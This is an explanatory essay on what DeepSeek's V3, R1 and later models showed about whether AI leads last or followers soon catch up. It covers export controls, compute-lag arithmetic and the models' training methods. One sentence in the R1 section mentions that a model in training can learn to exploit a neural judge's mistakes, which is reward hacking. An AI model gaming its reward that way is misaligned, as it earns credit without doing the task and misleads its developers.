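# What DeepSeek's 2025 models showed about leads and imitation in AI competition

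## The two accounts and what DeepSeek released

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone could download for free. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. The best-known product built on one is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 model in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On 27 January DeepSeek's chat app passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US store. AI stocks fell around the world that day, and shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 16.9 percent, as Choe (2025) reported in *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut*.

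DeepSeek released its app on 10 January, ten days before R1. Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) describes the app as running on V3, a model from the previous month. R1 arrived as an option labelled DeepThink on the company's chat site. Within days, people were treating the model, the app and the share prices as one story, and both sides of an argument about AI competition took that story as proof of what they already believed. They disagreed about whether a country that leads in AI can stay ahead, and whether it would gain anything by doing so.

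### The lead-based account and the fast-follower account

According to the lead-based account, the front-runner in AI can keep its lead long enough, or widen it fast enough, to decide the competition. In the most extreme version, the front-runner gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In milder versions, it wins the important markets or gains a military edge that its rivals cannot match.

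The account contains three claims. The first is that, at a given date, one country has the most capable models in existence (the frontier) and its rivals' best models are measurably weaker. The second is that this lead lasts, either because the rivals cannot close the gap or because the leader keeps improving. The third is that, because of the lead, the country in second place ends up with less security, wealth or influence than it would have had in first. A lead could exist but vanish every few months. It could also last a decade without affecting any of these outcomes, if the follower's models were good enough for everything its companies and armed forces wanted to do.

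In January 2025 few people denied that American companies were ahead, but some doubted that the lead would last. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, rates DeepSeek's models as broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, which leaves a gap of several months. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collects reactions from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. One of them, Michael Horowitz, wrote that the United States was still ahead, but that DeepSeek's ability to build on other companies' models suggested that moving first might bring only a limited advantage in this generation of AI.

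That is close to the fast-follower account, the view that rivals reproduce each advance soon and at lower cost, so no lead lasts long enough to matter much. It also makes three claims: rivals catch up soon, they do it cheaply, and being second does them little harm. A rival might catch up within months but only by spending as much as the leader did. Or it might catch up quickly and cheaply but still lose, because customers had already settled on the leader's products or the leader had used its head start to do something irreversible.

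Many Chinese companies had made following others their business plan well before R1. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The interviewer gave the usual reasoning, that a new generation of models appears every few months, so a Chinese company need only follow and focus on applications. Liang, whose company later became the main example for the fast-follower account, agreed with only part of this. "In the face of disruptive technologies, moats created by closed source are temporary," he said, using "moats" to mean protection from competitors, and he added that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. But he also said that replication takes time and money even when there are no secrets to uncover, and he gave Nvidia's chips as an example of a wide moat. People often put China one or two years behind the United States,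 but Liang said the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower if it only imitated.

A lead can also last even when imitation is cheap. In a passage that CSIS quotes, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argues that when a discovery makes training cheaper, companies spend the savings on training smarter models because more intelligent systems are so valuable. On this view, a follower's efficient methods also help the leader, which has more chips to use them on.

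The two camps can even agree on the size of the gap. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, put models that anyone can download less than a year behind the best private ones. That compares open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with America. Someone who expects an eight-month lead to be decisive and someone who expects it to be trivial will both find the figure consistent with their view. Measuring the lag, the number of months between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and a follower's matching it, can settle whether rivals catch up soon, but not how much the leader gains in the meantime.

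### The four disputed claims

After R1 the quarrel between the two accounts came down to four claims about policy and technology.

According to one account, American leads in AI last. R1 is evidence against this if it shows that DeepSeek closed the gap for good, and evidence for it if R1 only reached a level that American companies had already passed. One release isn't enough to tell which happened, so DeepSeek's later models matter as much as R1.

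Another is that export controls work. These American rules, in force since October 2022, limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Rush Doshi, another of the fellows in Froman, described two schools of thought. The people he called downplayers suspected that DeepSeek had a covert supply of advanced chips, and expected the controls to constrain China because future uses of AI would need more computing power. The hypers thought that DeepSeek had got chips despite the controls, innovated around them, or both, and concluded that the controls were a mistake. Much of this disagreement is about what "work" means. CSIS defended the controls but granted that they could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, and Horowitz wrote that such controls generally only cause delay. Someone who wanted the rules to keep China out of advanced AI altogether will judge them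 more harshly on the same evidence.

The claim that imitation is easy depends on how much of R1 was imitation. CSIS found that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them private, while others were new. If DeepSeek mainly copied, leads shrink because knowledge leaks, and better secrecy might slow that. If it mainly invented, the United States has a capable rival, and guarding American secrets would do little about it.

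The last claim is that racing is worthwhile, where racing means speeding up AI development and accepting more risk to stay ahead of a rival or overtake one. Many commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and wanted a burst of American investment in response. That makes sense if the extra speed produces a lead that lasts and is worth having. If rivals copy each advance within months, the leader has taken the extra risk for a short-lived gain. Kat Duffy, also writing in Froman, questioned whether the lead is worth having. She argued that most countries want useful AI quickly more than they want the largest possible model, and that by forcing Chinese developers to economise, the United States risked making China the leading supplier of the AI those countries would buy.

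### How the models work

Several of these disputes involve technical terms. A language model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight, or parameter. Developers *train* the model with an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the long opening stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A shorter stage, post-training, then refines the model for particular uses. *Running* the finished model, which engineers call inference, happens every time someone asks it a question. Training and inference both use compute, the amount of calculation available to a developer, which depends mainly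 on the number and quality of its chips. A company short of chips may therefore be unable to train a better model or to serve its existing one to many customers.

A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. The developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. With a closed model, customers send questions to the company's computers and never receive a copy of the model. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use. It did not publish the training data.

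R1 is a *reasoning model*, meaning its developers trained it to work through many intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "a sugar cube" and made up a justification. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and correctly answered "coffee". Each extra step uses more compute and makes the customer wait longer.

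*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It can be cheap, and some researchers have substantially improved a model with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. The method also works on closed models, because it requires only the teacher's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation requires an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. A follower that relied only on distillation could come close to the leader but would still have to wait for the leader's next model.

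### The company and its releases

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015 that used machine learning to trade. High-Flyer also brought computing expertise and chips. High-speed trading firms run their own data centres and spend heavily on making them faster, and by mid-2022, before the export controls began, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had as many, all of them large technology firms. Liang said in the 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that bans on advanced chips were. The company took no outside investment until May 2026, when it raised $7 billion.

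People in the industry knew DeepSeek before R1. In May 2024 it released V2 at about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices in response. CSIS argues that R1's combination of quality and low cost should have surprised nobody, because AI had been getting cheaper at a similar rate for years. People were surprised, however, that the next step in this trend came from a Chinese laboratory whose staff had trained almost entirely in China. The episode was therefore stronger evidence about who could get close to the frontier than about how fast costs were falling.

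The main releases, with dates from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), run as follows:

- 26 December 2024: V3, a general-purpose model. DeepSeek (2024) gave its size as 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active at any one moment, a design that saves compute.
- 20 January 2025: R1, the reasoning model, which DeepSeek built on the base of V3. Six small models distilled from R1 came out with it.
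- 28 May 2025: R1-0528, an update that raised R1's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 70.0 to 87.5 percent.
- 21 August 2025: V3.1, a single model that can either reason at length or answer directly, which DeepSeek called its first step toward agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools.
- 1 December 2025: V3.2, which DeepSeek (2025) placed at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, along with a more powerful variant that it compared to Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.
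- 24 April 2026: a preview of V4, in a large version of 1.6 trillion parameters and a smaller one of 284 billion.

DeepSeek never released an R2. From V3.1 onward it built reasoning into its general-purpose models, so V4 succeeded both V3 and R1. DeepSeek (2026) said that the large version of V4 rivalled the best closed models and, in general knowledge, trailed only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that it also came with the "full support" of chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The finished versions followed in July and August 2026. In September the company released V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of a new design, which it updated on 17 October.

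DeepSeek's prices were low throughout the series. For R1 it charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, or about 27 times as much, according to VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. These prices are what customers paid to run the models, which is separate from what DeepSeek spent on making them, including the figure of under $6 million for training V3 that became widely associated with the episode.

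## Theories of why technological leads last or erode

Long before R1, some scholars described how a technological lead can sustain itself or even grow, and others described how rivals close the gap. Several of these processes can run at the same time. For example, a leading company may be learning from its customers while its employees leave for competitors, and what happens to its lead depends on which process moves faster.

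### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The usual argument for expecting one is that an AI system good enough to do the work of AI researchers can help build a better system, which does that work better still. Progress then speeds up for whoever has the best system, and a lead of a few months could turn into an enormous difference in capability. This process is commonly called an intelligence explosion.

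Whether one AI system or several would come to dominate depends partly on timing. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on this question, compares how quickly the first powerful system gains power with the lag before the next one appears. If a rival is seven months behind and the leader goes from modest to overwhelming superiority in three months, the rival has no time to respond. If the same change takes five years, the rival reaches each stage shortly after the leader, and the two stay roughly comparable.

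Commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Otherwise, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional, partly because a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output.

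Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leader might gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress is gradual. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI progress is 10 to 100 times faster than progress was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as those 30 years.

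Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how anyone could get that far ahead. In it, projects either publish their innovations or hoard them. Suppose the field publishes 100 innovations a year, the leader hoards 12 and its nearest rival hoards 10. After five years the leader can use 560 innovations and the rival 550. The gap keeps widening even though the leader produces only a small part of all innovation. Leaks, spying and sales would narrow it, but Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

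Kokotajlo called this an argument by analogy. Assuming fast but continuous progress, he put the chance of one project gaining the ability to take over at 30 percent or more. His model leaves out independent discovery, which matters here because CSIS found that American companies already knew some of the techniques DeepSeek used and had kept them secret. In those cases, hoarding preserved the leaders' advantage only until DeepSeek found the same techniques.

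Even a very large lead may fall short of the world domination that Bostrom had in mind. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz distinguishes whether some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive advantage from whether the United States could build that technology soon enough to justify the effort, and doubts that it could. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted. China is much closer to it in strength than any of those opponents were.

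### Decisive economic advantage

A lead could also compound through the economy, without conquest. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses its title as the name for a situation in which feedback widens an initial lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance within the relevant period.

The report models a leader and a follower through the gaps between them: in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in the hardware they have to run it. The gap in income is

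Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where Δy is the gap in income per person, Δκ the gap in capital per person, Δx the gap in quality and Δz the gap in deployment. All are on a logarithmic scale, and α is the share of output that goes to capital. The quality of a country's AI is therefore only one part of its economic advantage. A follower with equally good models can still fall behind if it uses them less.

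The gaps also affect each other over time. Wide deployment produces data and experience that improve the AI, better AI is worth deploying more widely, and the extra income pays for more hardware. This feedback can widen the gaps faster than imitation narrows them, even when each gap would close on its own. In an invented example that leaves hardware aside, imitation shrinks the quality gap and the deployment gap by 20 percent a year each, but each gap also adds 30 percent of its size to the other every year. If the two gaps start equal, both grow by 10 percent a year. With feedback of 10 percent instead of 30, both shrink by 10 percent a year and the follower catches up. More generally, a lead of this kind grows when the product of the two feedback rates exceeds the product of the two rates of decay.

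Nobody knows the real rates, so Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of them. A shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that between 40 and 60 percent of the runs reached a hundredfold income gap that was still growing, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded to it. In 96 percent of those runs, better AI directly sped up AI progress, and where an intelligence explosion drove the result, the median time to reach the threshold was about ten years. Only 82 runs reached it without that mechanism, nearly all because the leader reinvested its income in hardware faster than the follower could. Those runs took a median of 14.5 years.

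The mechanism behind a lead also affects whether a follower can still keep it from becoming lasting. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower could try to slow the leader's research and restrict its expansion once the leader's income was five times its own. These efforts prevented more than 90 percent of the lasting leads that came from reinvestment, but only 12 percent of those that came from an intelligence explosion.

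The 40 to 60 percent figure depends on the ranges of values Sytsma chose to try, so it is not a probability. The model also assumes AI that can do all human work, which R1 and its competitors could not do. The model is more useful here for distinguishing gaps that people tend to treat as one. Sytsma takes DeepSeek to have shown that a follower could contest a lead in capability, but leaves open whether it could do the same in deployment and infrastructure.

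### Imitation and its limits

The best-known reason to expect followers to catch up is what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the "advantage of backwardness". A country that is behind can use research that others have paid for, avoid their dead ends, and spend what it saves on improving the result. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz explained that competition gives states a reason to learn from each other, so the weapons of the major powers end up looking "much the same all over the world".

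In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) objected that international relations scholars had assumed imitation was easy and had not studied when it succeeds. If it were easy, they argued, states would have little reason to pay for innovation instead of waiting to copy others. They argued that an imitator has an advantage only if it can acquire the necessary factories, laboratories and skills without great difficulty, and if the innovator's know-how spreads.

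Both conditions held around 1900. In 1905 the Japanese navy relied mostly on British-built warships, and by 1913 Japan had commissioned two that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, within a few years. But weapons then became far more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and tiny errors can ruin it. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface are enough to make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such errors is tacit, meaning that people learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Andrea Gilli says that an imitator can no longer reproduce a foreign weapon by kidnapping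 one key engineer.

The Gillis' main modern case is China's J-20 fighter. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also had help from Russia and Israel, and spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. The J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and the Gillis judged it inferior in several respects. Copying also saved only a modest amount of money, since each J-20 cost an estimated $100 million to $120 million, against about $143 million for an F-22. Even the United States would have struggled to build more F-22s after it stopped making them in 2011. A 2017 study put the cost of restarting production at $10 billion.

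This argument is weaker for AI models than for fighter jets, because a copy of a model's weights works exactly as the original does and requires no precision machining. The Gillis' reasoning applies better to advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, and to building AI into weapons, which they expected to become steadily harder. It also applies to training, up to a point, because running thousands of chips together for weeks takes skills that a newcomer lacks. DeepSeek was hardly a newcomer, since its parent High-Flyer had a large stock of chips and experience of running data centres. R1 is therefore compatible with the view that imitation is hard for countries without the right base.

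Knowledge about AI also spreads more easily than knowledge about jet engines. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin notes that Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with their models and that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. Graylin compares AI with nuclear weapons, which only the United States had for four years, and argues that software and know-how are even harder to secure than fissile material. Bostrom himself warned in a 2017 paper on openness in AI that publishing code and science could make the competition closer.

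Secrecy slows imitation but cannot stop it. Even a company that publishes nothing shows that a capability is possible when it releases a product, so its rivals no longer have to wonder whether to try. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall after such a demonstration because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

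### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help leaders as well as followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model both effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start from the fall in the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Chips had become cheaper for the same performance, and better algorithms needed less calculation.

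In the model, a developer invests *i* dollars in training. A function *H*, for hardware, converts the money into *b* operations of compute, so *b* = *H*(*i*). A function *A*, for algorithms, converts the compute into performance *p*, so

*p* = *A*(*b*) = *A*(*H*(*i*))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A capability is what the model can do as a result, such as solving coding problems. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes some threshold.

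Both *H* and *A* improve each year, so the same investment buys more performance. Any given level of performance becomes cheaper, and more developers can afford it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. A developer whose budget stays the same also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.

An example with a large company, a smaller one and an individual illustrates the combination. At first, none of them can afford a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company gets X first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has developed capabilities that nobody else has. On this theory, followers reproduce old capabilities at ever lower cost, while leaders keep producing the new ones.

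The basic version makes three simplifications, which Pilz and colleagues relax in turn. First, it holds every developer's investment constant, but the largest have increased theirs much faster than the rest, which widens the lead. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, released in 2023. Second, it assumes that all developers are equally efficient, but leading companies discover many improvements first and increasingly keep them private. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 and disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4. Such methods also favour the leader, at least until they spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs.

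The remaining simplification is that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Without this assumption, followers do better, because they can pay to use a leader's model, download one with open weights, or steal one. Distillation also lets them benefit from models they did not train.

A follower may also be unable to use every improvement it learns about. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly with a lot of compute. It measures them by compute-equivalent gain, the compute a baseline model needs divided by the compute a more efficient model needs for the same performance. In experiments on small language models, methods that work at any scale together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, gave an estimated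 gain of 20 to 50 times on translation tasks, but its benefits emerge mainly in larger models. A developer with very little compute would miss much of that gain, though DeepSeek had more than enough to use it.

The leader's advantage shrinks where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth little and followers can catch up. Customers may still stay with the leader if its products are built into software they already use. In direct contests such as financial trading, though, even a small lead can matter a great deal, because the slightly better competitor may get most of the reward.

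### Turning a compute gap into a lag

With assumed growth rates, the model can express a lead in months. Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and that both increase their compute 2.5 times a year. Both also have access to better methods, which make a given amount of compute three times as effective each year. The follower's effective compute, meaning its compute adjusted for better methods, then grows by 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 times a year.

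The follower reaches the leader's present level after *T* years, when 7.5 to the power *T* equals 10. Taking natural logarithms gives

*T* = ln 10 / ln 7.5 ≈ 2.30 / 2.01 ≈ 1.1 years

or about 14 months. By then the leader has multiplied its own effective compute by ten and is 14 months ahead again. The follower never catches up, yet it matches every achievement in a little over a year. Someone could describe this as a permanent lead or as rapid imitation and be right either way.

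Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, halving the follower's compute adds only about four months. Stopping its compute from growing would have a much larger effect. The follower would then need 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level, and the lag would lengthen by about ten months for every further year of the leader's growth.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best chips covered by American export controls were 23.6 times as powerful as the best chips outside them, and that changes to the rules could reduce this to 3.54 times. If the two sides' total compute differed by the same ratios, the lags would be about 19 months and 7.5 months, respectively. But these ratios compare single chips, and a follower can buy more of the weaker ones or use better ones it already owns.

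Suppose the true lag is seven months, consistent with the gap of several months that CSIS reported. At the same growth rates, that implies an effective ratio of 7.5 to the power 7/12, or about 3.2. This is about a third of the 10 assumed in the example, and something has to account for the difference.

The follower might have more chips than outsiders think. Or the leader might use less of its compute for training, since a company with hundreds of millions of customers needs many of its chips to serve them. In either case, the overall tenfold ratio would be the wrong one to use.

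Better methods could also fill the gap. Sanderson and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, was about 11 times as efficient to train as Llama 3.1-405B, a comparable model from the American company Meta. The comparison is rough, because the two models used different chips and differed in many other ways. It is also weak evidence about the closed American models, whose developers may have had equally good methods. The follower's methods would have to be three times as efficient as the leader's to explain the whole difference, but Pilz and colleagues would expect the leader to be more efficient.

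If the follower learned from the leader's outputs, it would need less compute to reach the same level. That would explain a shorter lag even if the follower had no extra chips or better methods.

Measurement could explain part of the difference. Tests with a ceiling make two models look equal when one is better. If the leader keeps a finished model private for seven months before releasing it, while the follower releases at once, a true lag of 14 months would look like seven.

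Faster growth is a less promising explanation. A follower with a tenth of the compute would be only seven months behind if effective compute grew about 52-fold a year, but that would require methods to improve roughly 21-fold a year instead of the threefold assumed in the example.

### What each account has to predict

Researchers who test a theory against a single case often distinguish hoop tests from smoking-gun tests. A hoop test is a prediction that the theory must get right to survive, though getting it right is only weak support. A murder suspect who was abroad on the day of the shooting can't have fired the gun, but being in town proves very little. A smoking-gun test strongly supports the theory if it passes, but doesn't rule the theory out if it fails. Seeing the suspect holding a smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but the suspect could still be guilty if nobody saw it.

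If the lead-based account is right and American leads last, American developers should reach most new capabilities before their rivals, and the lag should persist for as long as their advantage in compute does. If the lag fell to almost nothing over several generations of models while the compute gap stayed wide, that would count heavily against the account. A stable lag would do little to confirm it, because the Pilz model also produces one when followers copy everything.

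Versions that predict a compounding lead have a stricter requirement, because they need some important gap to grow. Suppose that AI research tools let the leader improve its methods sixfold each year while the follower managed only threefold, and that the leader kept the extra gains to itself. In the example above, the follower's lag would grow from 14 months to about 26 in three years. If the lag grew like that while both sides added compute at the same rate, it would be close to conclusive evidence of a compounding lead. A shorter lag would not refute every such version, though. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months but becomes more valuable, because much more progress happens each month.

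The fast-follower account requires followers to match leaders repeatedly and at low cost, counting failed experiments, salaries and chips as well as the final training run. If well-funded rivals tried for years to reproduce an important capability and failed, as Chinese engineers did with jet engines, the general claim that imitation is easy would be wrong. Good evidence for the account would be several followers independently matching new capabilities within months, each with much less compute than the leader. To show that being second does little harm, followers would also have to get similar economic and military benefits from their models.

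A follower's speed alone does not show whether it copied or invented, but a company that reaches a new capability before there is a stronger model to distil must have done at least part of the work itself.

| Finding | If leads last | If rivals soon follow | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follower matches a capability some months after the leader | Expected | Expected | Very little |
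| The price of a given capability falls steeply | Expected | Expected | Very little |
| The lag nears zero while the compute gap stays wide | The account fails | Expected | Counts against lasting leads |
| The lag lengthens while both sides add compute at the same rate | Expected if leads compound | Hard to explain | Strongly supports compounding |
| Well-funded rivals fail for years to reproduce a major capability | Expected | The account fails | Counts against easy imitation |
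| Rivals match the models but gain much less from using them | Expected if deployment or hardware decides the outcome | Hard to explain | Shows that matching a model is not enough |

DeepSeek came close to o1's level at a small fraction of OpenAI's price. This was a considerable achievement, and it belongs in the first two rows. But at the growth rates assumed above, a follower with a tenth of the compute could match a leading model within about 14 months, and the leader would still be ahead at that point.

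## How DeepSeek built its models and what they cost

The figure of under $6 million comes from a table of chip hours in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It covers only V3's final training, and DeepSeek stated in the report that it had left out earlier research. Whether the figure is surprisingly low depends on how DeepSeek saved computation and what other developers were paying by then.

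### How V3 saves computation

Each of V3's 61 layers has an attention step, which lets the model draw on earlier parts of the text, followed by a larger feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. DeepSeek made V3 a *mixture of experts*, so each token passes through only some of the model's weights, whereas in a conventional, or dense, model it passes through all of them. In every layer after the first three, DeepSeek divided the feed-forward network into one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others, of which only eight process any given token.

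A small component called a router picks the eight. It gives each expert a score for how well it suits the token, keeps the eight highest scores and rescales them so that they add up to 1. If *u* is the list of numbers that represents the token, *S* the shared expert, *Eᵢ* a chosen expert and *gᵢ* its rescaled score, the output is

*u* + *S*(*u*) + Σ *gᵢEᵢ*(*u*)

V3 doesn't use the other 248 experts for that token, so only about one in 18 of its parameters is active at a time. All 671 billion parameters must still be in memory, because the next token may need a different set of eight experts.

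Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which overloads some chips while others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied on an adjustable bonus that affects only which eight experts the router picks. After each training step, it slightly lowered the bonus of overused experts and raised that of underused ones. In a trial on a model with 229 billion parameters, switching from the penalty to the bonus raised the score on a set of programming problems from 40.2 to 46.3 percent, though a general knowledge score fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

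DeepSeek also compressed the attention memory. To avoid repeating work, a language model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read. V3 has 128 attention heads, each with 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, so the ordinary method would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576 numbers, about a 57th as many: 512 from which it works out the keys and values when it needs them, and 64 that carry the token's position. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a smaller saving of about 93 percent over standard attention, and reported that the method took a team several months to develop. The method is mainly useful when the model is serving customers, so it helps explain DeepSeek's low prices more than its low training cost.

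The other large saving came from lower-precision arithmetic. Developers commonly train large models with 16 binary digits, or bits, per number. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of V3's multiplications, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. But an 8-bit format covers only a narrow range of values. If one number in a large table is far bigger than the rest, scaling the whole table to fit it can round the small numbers to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, using groups of 128 for the data passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights.

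Adding up thousands of 8-bit products also caused errors, because DeepSeek's chips kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In one test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. To reduce it, DeepSeek moved the running total into a 32-bit store after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention step, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, 8-bit training changed the prediction error by less than 0.25 percent.

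DeepSeek said it was the first to demonstrate 8-bit training on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had been training this way for some time. Both claims may be true, since those laboratories publish little about their methods.

### Working around slower links between chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia developed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the export controls of October 2022, as Gregory Allen of CSIS explained in testimony to the US House science committee. It calculates as fast as the H100, the chip it replaced, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

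Slow links between chips are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips constantly had to send tokens to one another. Without further measures, communication would have taken about as long as calculation.

The links inside a server carried 160 gigabytes a second, while the links between servers carried only 50. DeepSeek therefore restricted the router to choosing each token's eight experts from at most four servers. Each token crossed the slow links no more than four times, and the fast links inside each server then carried it to its experts.

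DeepSeek's engineers also wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe. Large training runs divide a model's layers among groups of chips, which pass batches of data along like stations on an assembly line. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends of the line and interleaves them, so that a chip can calculate on one batch while data from another is in transit. Nearly all the communication then happened during calculation, but 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip had to manage the traffic instead of training the model. In the same report, DeepSeek asked chip designers to build separate hardware for that job.

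A company with H100s would have had less need for these workarounds. But the mixture of experts, the compressed memory and the 8-bit arithmetic are useful on any chip, and DeepSeek published them all. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy any published improvement almost immediately.

### How R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek made R1 through a longer process that used R1-Zero's answers.

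The questions were ones whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems with a known result and programming tasks with tests. A correct mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a separate reward for formatting the response properly. DeepSeek did not grade the steps leading to an answer. It also did not use another neural network to judge these answers, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

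For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. The training method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, compares the answers in such a group with one another. Each answer's *advantage* is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean) / standard deviation

where *rᵢ* is that answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

If only one answer in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. (If all four have the right layout, the layout reward cancels out.) The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which average 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is therefore 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answer more likely and those in the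 wrong answers less likely.

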